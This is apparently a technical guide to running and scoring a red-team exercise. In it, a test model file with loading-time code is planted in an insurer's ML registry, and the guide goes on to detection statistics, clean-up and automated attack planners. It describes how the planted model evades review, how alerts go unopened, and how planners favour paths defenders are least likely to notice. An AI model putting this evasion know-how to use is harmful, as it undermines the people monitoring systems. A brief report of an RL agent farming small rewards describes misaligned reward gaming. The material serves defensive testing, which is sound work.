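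In the isolated copy, the test payload passes every check but one: when the log server is off, the model takes 30 seconds longer to load because the code waits for a reply. On a live machine, someone might mistake that delay for a fault, so the red team cuts the wait to less than a second. The full emulation also reveals a gap in the monitoring. The web proxy records the upload of the marker, but no rule triggers an alert from that record.

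In week two, deployment systems correctly reject the model with the wrong hash, but the error message goes to a shared mailbox, where nobody opens it for two days. The marker triggers an alert within minutes. On Wednesday an employee in the control group requests the test model, and the import check blocks it because it includes its own code. An analyst reasonably closes the ticket as "blocked", but could also have asked whether anyone had obtained the model another way.

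The red team has not got the file through the check by Friday's deadline, so on Monday of week three the senior data scientist copies it into the registry and logs the time of the leg-up. On Tuesday an employee loads the model on the first named machine, and the connection to the log server produces a medium-priority alert that nobody opens. The red team keeps to its plan instead of trying to attract more attention, and loads the model on the second machine on Thursday. An analyst then sees two similar alerts and opens both.

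By Monday of week four, the analyst has traced both connections to the same model file. The analyst asks the data science team whether the model has any reason to contact that server, and the team says it doesn't. The company declares an incident and disconnects both machines. On Tuesday afternoon, the incident manager proposes shutting down the whole registry, which would stop the sorting of claims letters.

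This decision is difficult because shutting down a system can be a sensible response to a real attack. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a similar problem in a three-month test the agency ran at an infrastructure organisation. The defenders discovered the red team on a server that managed other systems, and the organisation's contacts for the test told the defenders that the intruders were testers. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut down the server, which would have significantly affected its business.

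The insurer's control group can let the shutdown go ahead, but that would delay customers' claims. It can also pause the exercise and reveal as little as possible, which would preserve secrecy for later steps, or it can end the exercise. The analysts have already read the alerts, found the file and called the right people, and they can list the remaining copies just as well once they know about the exercise. The control group leader therefore ends the exercise before anyone touches the registry and tells the defenders that afternoon.

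The insurer's red team has no targets left, but a longer exercise might have continued in another form, as CISA's test did. Over several weeks, CISA's defenders removed the red team's access until it had a foothold on only four machines. The testers and their contacts then agreed that the defenders would keep reporting what they saw but stop blocking it. This let the testers pursue their remaining targets, but it ended the test of how well the defenders could expel an intruder.

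The debrief takes place in week five. The European Commission's rules for large tests give the red team four weeks just to write its report, but with only one file to discuss, both sides can prepare in a few days. They put their records on a single timeline, and for each step the defenders list what they detected and the log entry that recorded it. The times will be needed later for scoring.

The group finds that the two-day gap in week three occurred because about 40 other medium-priority alerts arrived that Tuesday, and the tool listed them by time without showing that this one involved a model. The group then discusses what the red team could have done with more time, which the ECB also recommends. The file stays in place until the meeting ends, with its log server switched off. The ECB prefers testers to clean up after this joint review, and the delay lets the defenders examine the evidence.

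### What can go wrong

The most likely failure is that copies of the file remain after everyone thinks it is gone, because machine learning systems routinely make copies, often without anyone asking.

| Where the copy is | How it got there | How the problem shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Download tools keep a local copy to save time | A machine can still load the model after the registry entry has gone | Clear the cache on every machine in the download record |
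| Container image | Somebody packaged the model with other software | The file returns whenever a new container starts | Rebuild the image without the file and withdraw the old one |
| Backup | A nightly job copied the registry | The file returns when somebody restores old data | Block its hash, and record when the backup expires |
| Fine-tuned descendant | A colleague used the model as a starting point | A new model runs the old code or gives the marked answer | Follow the training records and retire the new model |

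Container images complicate removal because they consist of layers. A file deleted in a later layer is hidden but remains in the earlier layer.

Models fine-tuned from the planted one are harder to find, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. The code that ran on loading may disappear if the training software saves only the weights, but some tools also copy a model's code files. A marked answer is part of the weights and may well survive fine-tuning. Converting a model to another format also changes the hash, so a search by hash can't find the converted copy. NVIDIA gives the example of a rule that production models must be in a safer format such as ONNX.

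Stray copies of a safe test payload are harder to detect because the payload does nothing on machines that are not on its list, and so leaves no entry in the exercise's log. The control group has to check the registry's download record every day instead.

An outage usually appears first as slow loading or failed jobs. The test payload may have caused it, or the defenders may have disconnected something important. The operations manager in the control group should watch the affected services throughout the exercise and compare the time of any fault with the red team's log. If a fault occurred close to a logged action, the group should stop the exercise and restore the approved model from a verified copy before looking for the cause, because investigating first would prolong the outage.

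The most dangerous mistake is to treat a real attack as part of the test. This happened with the EICAR test file, whose original definition set no limit on what could follow its 68 characters. A computer worm called Bat/Bwg.a began with those characters, and according to AMTSO, many antivirus products at first reported it as the harmless test file. EICAR and the vendors later limited the file to 128 characters.

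The control group should never dismiss an alert just because it contains the agreed marker. The file's hash, the machine and the time must all match the red team's log. If any of them does not match, the group suspends the exercise and lets the defenders investigate a possible intruder. When the leader tells the defenders about the test, they should also get an exact list of the red team's actions and the time of the last one, because they may otherwise attribute the next odd alert to the test.

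### Proving that the file has gone

Poor clean-up can give a later attacker a way in. After phishing failed, the red team in CISA's test found a web shell, a small program that lets a visitor run commands on a web server, and used it to enter the organisation's network. An outside party had left the web shell behind after earlier security testing, and the defenders did not know it was there.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* tells testers to remove their tools, and any files the tools created, from a client's systems. Companies should also disable or delete the accounts they set up for the test. The insurer has to shut down the log server, delete the scanner rule for the marker and withdraw the false password. After delivering its final report, the red team deletes any sensitive material it still holds.

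A list of deletions proves only that people removed the copies they knew about. To look for others, the insurer has two people search by different methods, without sharing results until both have finished. One searches storage for the file's hash and the marker's text. The other starts from the registry's download record and traces where each copy went.

Comparing the results gives a rough estimate of how many copies both searches missed. If the first search finds *a* copies, the second finds *b*, and *m* copies are found by both, the estimated total is *ab/m*. Suppose the first search finds 12 copies and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14, but the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so one copy is probably still missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but a copy that is easy to find one way is often easy to find the other way, so the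 true number may be higher. At the insurer, a third search finds the missing copy in an old container image.

The control group then tries to use the file. It requests the model by its old name from the registry and both named machines, starts new containers from the current images, and expects every attempt to fail. It also restores a backup from week three in the isolated copy, where the import check should now reject the file by its hash. The European Commission requires testers to plan for such a restoration, because a backup may contain tools from the test.

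The owner of each system signs for the copies removed from it. The insurer can't delete one file from its backups without damaging the rest, so that entry on the list stays open and a named person is responsible for it. The file's hash stays blocked until the last of those backups expires.

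## Measuring detection and response

The insurer's analysts opened the alerts about the test model two days after it first loaded. That is only one result, and another file might have gone unnoticed for a month. Suppose that a year later the insurer runs a larger exercise. An employee in the control group requests eight different test models, and the group lets through any that the import check blocks. All eight load on the same day, on eight machines, and stay in place for 30 days. The defenders detect five of them, on days 1, 2, 4, 9 and 15.

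### What to score

"Detected" can mean several things, so the control group has to define it before the exercise starts. At the insurer, a file counts as detected when an analyst concludes that it may be part of an attack and starts to investigate. Before that, a tool has to record the event and a rule has to turn the record into an alert, and the control group scores each stage separately.

| Stage | Files that reached it | Successes | Rate |
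|---|---|---|---|
| A log recorded the suspicious event | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| A rule raised an alert | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| An analyst judged the alert correctly | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The overall rate is the product of the three rates, 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/8, or 62.5%. Each stage missed one file. One machine logged nothing, one event was logged but matched no rule, and an analyst closed one alert as normal model training, much as an investigator did in Wood's 2023 exercise.

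A dismissed alert is a different failure from a missing one. Without an alert, nobody has a chance to respond, and the remedy is better logging or a new rule. If an analyst dismisses an alert, the tools have already detected the activity, and buying a better one would probably just produce another alert to dismiss. The analyst may have lacked time, information about the model, or somebody to ask. The analyst may also write an exception that silences the next alert. Alerts that nobody opens need a separate count, since they usually point to workload and not to poor judgement.

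A government organisation that CISA tested had both problems. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the red team read the security staff's email and saw them receive low- and medium-severity alerts without responding. Thousands of false positives, some with higher severity, had obscured the real alerts. Paganini (2026) adds in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that staff eventually reviewed some alerts the red team had caused, but marked them as false positives because they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did. The insurer's control group can get the same information from the ticket system without reading anyone's email.

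Correct judgement also includes dismissing false alarms, because an analyst who escalates every alert will never miss an attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate alerts, measures both kinds of error. Its agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and escalated 85 of 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced human analysts recognise 85 to 90% of real attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms, but this estimate comes from operational data, not the same test. The insurer can estimate its own false-alarm figure from the ordinary tickets its analysts handled during the 30 days.

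The two times that matter are time to detection and time to containment. Time to detection runs from when the model loads, the first event a defender could have seen, to the analyst's judgement. Time to containment runs from that judgement until the machines known to be affected can no longer run the file or reach other systems. Definitions vary. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a set of 20 experiments with AI attackers and AI defenders, measures time to detection up to the defender's first alert or responsive action, so an alert that nobody acted on could count as a detection. Its fastest detection took 8 minutes, and the attacker still went on to compromise every machine.

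Counting compromised machines doesn't replace measuring the times to detection and containment. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which used practice networks, one AI defender detected the attack at 32 minutes, contained it at 48 minutes and lost no machines. Another also lost no machines, even though it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and watched for Windows tools while the attacker used Linux ones.

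A short containment time can also mean that the responders stopped too early. They might isolate the one machine they know about and close the incident while other copies still work. The last score is therefore the share of copies found:

share found = copies the responders found / all copies the control group knows of

The control group knows from its download records that the five detected models had spread to 14 places, including caches and container images. The responders find 11 of these, or 79%. If a fifteenth copy turns up during the clean-up, the share falls to 73%. The calculation excludes copies of the three undetected models because nobody was looking for them.

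### How much eight files can show

The detection rate is *p* = *x*/*n*, the number of files detected divided by the number planted. For this exercise, 62.5% is exact. But managers usually want to know how often their defenders would catch similar files in future, and eight trials leave that very uncertain. A Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

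centre = (*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²)

half-width = *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

Here *z* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Since *z*² is about 3.84, the centre is the detection rate after adding roughly two detections and two misses to the insurer's results. This pulls the estimate towards 50%, noticeably for eight files and hardly at all for several hundred. The half-width shrinks as the number of files grows. For five out of eight, the centre is 58.4% and the half-width is 27.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 31% to 86%. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times, roughly 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

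The formula in most introductory textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly with so few trials. If the defenders had found all eight files, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that they could never miss one. The Wilson interval for eight out of eight is 68% to 100%.

So the insurer can't tell whether its defenders catch a third of such files or most of them. Even with 25 detections out of 40 files, the interval would be 47% to 76%, and few companies will want to plant and retrieve that many files. A small exercise is more useful for finding where detection fails than for estimating how often it fails.

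### Counting the files that nobody found

The five detected files took an average of (1 + 2 + 4 + 9 + 15)/5 = 6.2 days to find. This average leaves out the three files the defenders missed, so it can improve when they do worse. If they had also missed the file they found on day 15, the average would have dropped to 4 days.

Statisticians call the three undetected files censored, because the insurer knows only that finding them would have taken more than 30 days. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of files still undetected after day *t*:

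*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over every detection day up to *t*

On each detection day, *dᵢ* is the number of files found and *nᵢ* is the number still in place and undetected just before. The fraction in brackets is the share of those *nᵢ* files not found that day, and multiplying these fractions gives the share that remained undetected through all the detection days.

| Day | Undetected before | Found | Share still undetected |
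|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 37.5% |

The median time to detection is day 9, the first day on which the share still undetected falls to 50% or less. Some software would report 12, halfway between days 9 and 15, because the share stays at exactly 50% between them. Both figures are uncertain, since a simple confidence interval for the median, taken from the second file to the seventh when ranked by detection time, runs from 2 days to more than 30 at about 93% confidence.

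A plain count would have produced the same table, because all eight files stayed in place until somebody found them or the exercise ended. The method becomes useful when a file is removed before either happens. If the control group had removed an undetected file on day 6 because it slowed a machine down, that file would count among those at risk on days 1, 2 and 4, but not after its removal. This is valid only if the reason for removal had nothing to do with how close the defenders were to finding the file.

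If fewer than half the files are found, the insurer cannot report a median. It can instead report the average number of days a file went undetected in the 30-day window, counting each missed file as 30 days. In this exercise that average is 121/8, or about 15 days, more than twice the 6.2-day average that leaves out the missed files.

### What breaks the numbers

These formulas treat the eight model files as independent trials, but they stop being independent once an analyst finds one, because any competent analyst will then search for others like it. Suppose four of the models report to one log server and four to another. An analyst who finds the first model on day 1 looks up every machine that has contacted its server, and finds two more models by day 4. The defenders deserve credit for the search, but the three finds amount to only one independent discovery.

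A standard correction replaces *n* with a smaller effective number of trials:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of files in each group and *ρ* measures how closely the results within a group go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of four and a *ρ* of 0.5, eight files are worth only 3.2 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens to about 19% to 92%. Nobody can estimate *ρ* well from eight files, so it is better to prevent the problem by giving each file its own server, marker and name. The control group should also record how the defenders came across each file. Files they found by following up an earlier discovery belong in a separate count, which is a useful measure of the response.

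Defenders may also guess that a test is on, for example because odd models tend to appear every autumn or a colleague in the control group has started asking about their workload. Some will look harder than usual, while others may ignore a strange alert because they assume it is part of the test. In the debrief, the control group can ask each analyst when they first suspected a test. If most guessed on day 8, the insurer should treat the five files still undetected as censored on that day. With three detections, it could say only that the median time to detection is more than 8 days. According to TIBER-EU's *Types of purple teaming*, if the defenders learn of a test very early, the two sides can continue it as an open war game in which each knows the other's aims. The staff still learn from that, but it produces no detection rate.

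A leg-up changes what the later stages measure. Suppose the import check blocked two of the eight models, the control group then let them through, and the defenders later detected both. The defenders also detected three of the six models that got in without help, or 50%. The overall rate of 62.5% is therefore the detection rate for models already inside, including two that a real attacker would not have got in. The analyst who handled the import tickets had also seen the names of those two models, which may have made them easier to spot. The insurer should report both rates and start the detection clock for the two models when they loaded, not when the import check blocked them.

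CISA's 2026 test shows how much results can differ before and after a red team is given access to a network. At a second organisation, in the water sector, three employees clicked on malicious links, and staff isolated their workstations after about 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The organisation's contacts then gave the red team a machine inside the network, without which CISA would have had little more to report. From there the testers took control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and access across the network, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources. The defenders eventually detected them again on a machine at the edge of the industrial network. An average over the whole test would hide both the excellent early response and the long gap before the next detection.

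### Published results

The water organisation's three quick containments are among the best recently published results. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that each malicious program raised only a medium-severity alert. The government organisation had received alerts of similar severity, so most of the difference was probably due to how people responded to them. However, the Wilson interval for three containments out of three is 44% to 100%, and three clicks in one phishing campaign are hardly independent.

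Earlier CISA assessments went worse for the defenders. CISA (2023) describes a two-phase test in which the red team first avoided detection and then tried to provoke a response. The target, a large organisation that CISA considered mature in its security, detected nothing in either phase. The second phase is useful in any exercise because it helps show whether the defenders missed a quiet attacker or would have missed almost anyone. In another assessment, which CISA (2024) designed partly to measure how long an intruder could stay, a federal agency failed to notice the red team for five months. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* lists a failure to analyse alerts properly every day among the causes. CISA publishes too few such reports to provide an average.

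*StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent figures on detection tools. In the study, 52 people in 12 teams, most of them from professional security companies, attacked copies of an industrial company's network while trying to set off as few alerts as possible. The researchers ran four detection products in seven configurations. Of 32 attack techniques, 11 raised no alert in any configuration. Yet the researchers had tuned configurations of two open-source tools for this network, and these had caught every planned attack in earlier tests. Rules that catch a rehearsed attack may do much worse against people who are free to vary it.

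The attackers could see the alerts almost immediately and change their approach, which real intruders usually can't, so the result probably understates the tools' performance somewhat. Between 68% and 95% of one open-source tool's alerts were false alarms, depending on the team, while one commercial product produced none. Severity labels were not comparable across products, since a "low" alert from one often meant a real intrusion and from another usually meant nothing. Kern and colleagues did not measure time to detection because they chose not to install logging on the attackers' machines. No analysts judged the alerts, so the results cover only the first two stages of the insurer's table.

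Regulators have more data than they publish. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests on the live systems of British financial firms and reports poorly tuned monitoring and weak detection of data leaving the firms. It counts 469 successful attacker tactics but gives no detection rates or times. None of these tests involved a planted model file, so the insurer has no outside benchmark for its 62.5% result, and its own next result will be a better comparison.

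### What the report should contain

Readers should be able to recalculate every figure in the report, so it needs to include the number of files behind each percentage, the definition of detection, when each time measurement started and ended, and how files that nobody found were treated. A mean time to detection of 6.2 days is misleading if the report omits that it covers only the five files detected out of eight.

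For large financial tests, the European Union's *Annex VII Details of the report summarizing the relevant findings* (2025) requires the summary to include the defenders' detections, any leg-ups given to the red team, departures from the plan, the root causes of successful attacks and a plan for fixing them. The ECB also wants the red team to state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. The insurer's managers should know if a beginner could have carried out an attack meant to imitate a sophisticated criminal group.

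Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the defenders write their own account and search all their logs for each step they missed. In the insurer's case, this search distinguishes the file that was never logged from the one that was logged but had no detection rule. The defenders can reject the red team's findings if they give reasons, and they may know things the testers don't, for example that a repair is already under way. They also list any changes they made to detection rules during the test, because a rule added on day 5 could explain a detection on day 9.

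### Turning findings into detection rules

Each of the insurer's three misses needs a different fix. The machine that logged nothing needs logging switched on, and somebody should check that the new entries name the model file. The insurer can add the model's name, the person who requested the model and a data science contact to the dismissed alert. It also needs a written procedure for when nobody knows who owns a system. Staff at CISA's government organisation had no such procedure, and Paganini reports that they waited when they were unsure.

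Only the file that had a log entry but no alert needs a new rule. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write detection rules, sets out the usual steps. The person or agent writing the rule reads a description of the attack, works out which data sources would have recorded it, builds and tests queries on those sources, and turns the result into a rule, often in Sigma, a vendor-neutral format. The red team's log makes this easier because it gives the exact time of the event the rule should catch. Before switching the rule on, the insurer should run the draft on a month of ordinary logs and count the false alarms.

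The easiest detection rule to write would match the test file's hash or marker, but it would catch almost nothing except that file. A better rule describes suspicious behaviour, such as a process that loads a model and then contacts a server that no approved model uses. CISA (2024) found that looking only for what was known to be bad had made it harder for the federal agency to detect other techniques.

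Even rules meant to be general may miss many attacks. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, built a program that uses 23 templates to turn findings from simulated attacks into draft Sigma rules. On two collections of harmful requests to language models not used to write the rules, the rules fired on 30% and 14% of the requests. They also fired on 7.7% of harmless requests. Those attacks are very different from a planted model file, but the results are a good reason to test a new rule on attacks its author has not seen.

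Rules also get weaker over time as analysts add exceptions to reduce false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. The insurer could give each exception an owner and an expiry date, so it lapses unless someone renews it.

### Running a retest

The insurer would learn very little from a retest with the same eight files. Its import check now blocks the old file from the first exercise by its hash, and analysts who attended a debrief will remember the later ones. The red team should therefore pair each old file it reuses with a new version that behaves the same way but has a different name, hash, marker and server. It makes these changes to prevent recognition, not to get past the scanner. Kern and colleagues did something similar when a team restarted, changing names and passwords but keeping the same possible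 attack paths.

| Old file | New version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Detected | The defenders have become better at detecting this behaviour |
| Detected | Missed | A rule or a person recognised the old file |
| Missed | Missed | The repair doesn't work, or nobody switched it on |
| Missed | Detected | Chance, or somebody wrote an exception for the old test file |

The red team should also include a few files whose behaviour is related but new. The control group should again count false alarms, because an increase in detections is weaker evidence of improvement if analysts now escalate every model that anyone loads.

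Suppose the defenders detect seven of eight new versions, up from five of eight the year before. This is weak evidence of progress, because if their true detection rate had not changed, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about 28% of the time. Even for a score of eight out of eight, that probability would be 10%. The insurer can get firmer evidence by testing the repairs one at a time. In the isolated copy, the red team can replay 50 slight variations of the event that had no detection rule and count the alerts. Human judgement is harder to retest, because the analysts must not know about the test and will see only a few files.

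Published reports on retests are encouraging but vague. The US Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E, reported for 2023 that military commands "almost always" did better in later assessments. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the testers. The Bank of England urges firms to check that repairs work in practice and to hire a different testing company each time. A new red team has habits that the defenders don't know, but it may be more or less skilled than the last one. The insurer should therefore give the new team the old list of behaviours and let it build its own files.

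## How software plans and carries out an imitation attack

The insurer can replay 50 variations of one event with a short script, because each replay is a single action with one expected result. A whole attack is harder to automate, since each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The first tools for automated emulation ran fixed lists of commands, while later ones use the results so far to choose each step.

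### From scripts to plans

Atomic Red Team, a free library of small tests, is the simplest kind of script. Each test carries out one ATT&CK technique on one machine, so a red team can easily repeat it and look for the matching log entry. But some attacks are visible only as a sequence. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of compressing files, which is usually harmless but becomes suspicious if someone has just gathered those files from several places and then sends them out of the company. A test of compression alone can't show whether defenders would recognize the sequence.

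A longer script can include the whole sequence, but an expert has to write it. MITRE's specialists write detailed scripts to evaluate security products, and Wang and colleagues counted only 17 of these in eight years. A fixed script also handles failed steps poorly.

Early uses of machine learning for attacks didn't solve this problem, because each improved only one step. In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully, of the security company ZeroFOX, presented a program that wrote Twitter messages to suit each recipient's interests. A year later, researchers trained a neural network called PassGAN on leaked passwords, which produced guesses that rule-based tools missed. Neither program could decide what an intruder should do after getting in.

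*Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that starts from a foothold inside a network and chooses its own moves. It combines classical planning, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, with random simulations to allow for what the attacker can't see. The team compared the planner with other methods in a simulation and used the tool to train defenders. This work led to Caldera, MITRE's free platform for automated emulation.

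### How Caldera links one action to the next

Caldera has a central server and a small remote-control program, called an agent, on each target machine. Agents make no decisions and only run the instructions they collect from the server. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) describes how the system chooses those instructions. Each possible action, called an ability, contains a command with blanks to fill in, the requirements for running it, and a parser that extracts useful facts from the command's output. The server stores those facts, and a planner uses them to choose the next ability. Abilities, agents and planners are plug-ins, so a red team can replace the planner and keep everything else.

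Planning researchers call an action's requirements its preconditions and its results its effects. The insurer could describe its scenario for the isolated copy of the pipeline like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the test model | The model is in the copied registry | Code is running on the machine |
| Search the settings | Code is running on the machine | The location of the false password |
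| Read the false password | Code is running, and its location is known | The false password |
| Upload a marker in place of the password | Code is running, and the red team has the false password | The marker is in the outside repository |

The red team does not have to give the planner the order of the actions. Uploading requires the password, finding the password requires a location, and finding the location requires running code, so only one order works. If the red team later adds another way to find the password, the planner can use it without changing the other rows. An action can run when all its preconditions are in *K*, the set of known facts, and running it adds its effects to *K*.

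In this scheme, *K* only grows. This simplification is reasonable while nobody is resisting, but the insurer's defenders will disconnect machines and replace passwords. A planner that still treats an old password as valid will waste time trying it, and may set off alerts that a more careful intruder would have avoided.

Someone also has to write the preconditions and effects. By 2022 Caldera had nearly a thousand abilities, and Alford and colleagues reported that new ones were being added faster than anyone could describe them in enough detail for goal-directed planning. The planners supplied with Caldera at the time therefore ran every ability in a chosen profile, either by fixed priority or in stages. Alford and colleagues warned that fake passwords would easily fool these simple planners, which would keep trying the passwords until none were left. If the insurer used one of these planners,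 its false password would probably seem more effective as a trap than it is.

### Planning without full knowledge

Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the starting position. An intruder on a data scientist's machine does not know which other machines exist or which of them hold a login for the registry. The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2019) lists seven parts of such a process, shown here with examples from the insurer.

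| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | Every way the network could really be | This machine does or does not hold a registry login |
| Actions, *A* | What the attacker can do | Search the machine, or try a login |
| Transition function, *T* | The chance that an action changes one state into another | A login attempt opens the registry |
| Reward, *R* | The value of a result, minus the cost of the action | 100 points for the registry, minus 1 for each search |
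| Observations, *Ω* | What the attacker may see after acting | "Nothing found" |
| Observation function, *O* | The chance of each observation, given the action and the resulting state | A search finds a login that is there 80% of the time |
| Initial belief, *b*₀ | The probability of each state at the start | A 30% chance that the login is there |

The attacker can't see the state, so it acts on its belief, *b*. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates the probability of each state *s*′:

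*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum runs over all the states *s* that the network might have been in before, and the attacker then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a search of the machine finds nothing. Searching doesn't move the login, so only the observation changes the belief. The chance that the login is there falls from 30% to (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1), or about 8%, and another machine now probably looks more promising. A solution to the whole problem is a policy, which gives the best action for every possible belief.

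Finding that policy takes far too much computing for all but small networks. Schwartz describes an earlier project by Carlos Sarraute and colleagues that had to split the task into separate problems, one for each machine.

A faster computer would not remove the objection that Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, raised. The method needs a list of everything the attacker might observe. That is possible for a question such as whether a machine has a particular weakness, because the answer is yes or no. But an intruder who extracts the passwords stored on a machine may get credentials for accounts it has never heard of, and it can't include those accounts in a plan beforehand. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty. They conclude that the software has to alternate between planning and acting, and in 2018 Caldera did this in a loop:

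1. Update the known facts.
2. Find the actions whose preconditions hold.
3. Build plausible plans that start with those actions.
4. Score each plan.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

The score of a plan is the sum of *R*(*aᵢ*)/*i*, where *R*(*aᵢ*) is the reward for the action in position *i*. Three actions worth 1, 2 and 10 points score 1/1 + 2/2 + 10/3, or about 5.3. If the attacker first has to take an extra step worth 1 point, the score drops to about 4.7, even though the total reward is higher. The formula therefore favours plans that reach high-reward actions quickly. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that some real attackers wait until they have reached every machine and then strike them all at once.

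In their laboratory simulation, planning ahead did better than taking actions in a fixed order or choosing the action with the best immediate reward. Caldera itself used a simpler planner that searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. This planner took over entire test networks, but Miller and colleagues had not tested it rigorously, and the search grew very quickly with the length of the plan and the number of possible actions.

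### Learning by trial and error in a simulated network

People have to describe to a planner what each action does. A reinforcement learning program instead tries actions and gradually adjusts its policy based on the rewards it receives. It may need thousands of attempts, most of them ineffective, so researchers train these programs in simulators.

Schwartz built an early simulator, the Network Attack Simulator, now usually called NASim. Its networks consist of groups of machines, with firewalls between the groups and services on each machine that an attacker may be able to exploit. The attacking program's reward is the value of the machines it takes over minus a penalty for each action. In one example, an attack on a file-transfer service carries a 3-point penalty and works 80% of the time, while one on a web service carries a 1-point penalty and works 20% of the time. If the program can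 keep trying, the average penalty per success is 3/0.8 = 3.75 points for the file-transfer attack and 1/0.2 = 5 points for the web attack. The program can learn from experience that the file-transfer attack is better on average, despite its larger penalty per attempt.

The learning programs started with a map of each network's connections and found the best attack paths in a range of small networks, but they failed on larger ones. The simulator records each service on each machine as present, absent or unknown, so even ten machines with five services each allow 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³.

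The file-transfer example also shows how software can learn the wrong lesson from a simulator. In NASim, an attack that fails may succeed by chance on the next attempt. Miller and colleagues assume that the same action in the same environment always has the same result, which is closer to what testers usually find. If an attack failed because the insurer had fixed the weakness, repeating it ten times would only add ten entries to the log. NASim doesn't penalise those entries, because its reward has no term for being noticed.

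Microsoft's CyberBattleSim has a similar purpose. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) write in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* that it models an intruder's movements after a break-in but is too abstract to represent defenders' responses well. They used CAGE Challenge 4, a more detailed simulation in which five automated defenders investigate and restore machines while the attacker takes up to 500 turns.

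Shaikh and colleagues combined a small language model, which set an aim every 20 turns, with a program trained by reinforcement learning, which chose one of ten actions each turn. The program earned 0.2 points for discovering a machine, 5 for taking one over and 1 for following the language model's aim. The best combination took over at least one machine in all 200 runs. The most successful of 14 language models working alone did so in 30% of runs. Reinforcement learning alone never did, and had settled into repeating one discovery action on almost every turn.

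This comparison is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it looks, because Shaikh and colleagues designed the rewards for the combination and did not adjust them for the program working alone. The language models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. The goal of one machine in 500 turns was also modest. Still, the study shows that a program can easily collect small rewards without carrying out an attack.

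None of these results came from a real company's network. Alford and colleagues point out that simulations often replace time with turns, but on a real network the attacker may act several times before seeing the result of its first move. A policy learned on one network may also work badly on another. The insurer's case would be even harder to simulate because the simulator would have to include the import check, the registry and the analyst who telephones the data science team. Building such a simulator for one exercise would probably cost more than running the exercise by hand.

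### The most likely path and the faithful one

Planning and reinforcement learning both look for the highest-scoring path, which may not be the one the imitated attacker would take. For example, if the red team's software has two ways to get from a data scientist's machine to the model registry, it will favor the one with the higher score even if the attacker would use the other.

| Step | Chance that it works | Chance that the defenders detect it |
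|---|---|---|
| Path A, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Path A, step 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Path B, each of three steps | 0.8 | 0.05 |

If all these events are independent, the chance that a step works unseen is its chance of working multiplied by its chance of escaping detection. The chances for the whole paths are:

A: (0.9 × 0.95) × (0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.30

B: (0.8 × 0.95)³ ≈ 0.44

An optimiser picks path B, although it has an extra step. That is the right choice if the insurer wants to know how easily someone could reach its registry undetected. But if the exercise imitates a criminal group that uses path A, the red team has to take path A, or the insurer will learn how it would fare against a different attacker.

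The choice also affects how much practice the defenders get. If an attempt ends as soon as a step fails or somebody notices, the defenders have about a 31% chance of detecting an attacker on path A and only 12% on path B. A program that maximises its chance of succeeding undetected will tend to choose attacks that give the defenders little to find.

The calculation for path B may underestimate the chance of detection. In the insurer's first exercise, an analyst opened a medium-priority alert only after a similar one had arrived. If analysts are more likely to investigate repeated alerts, three quiet steps are easier to detect than calculated. Path B loses its advantage once the chance of detection at each step exceeds about 16%, and few companies know their own detection rates well enough to rule that out.

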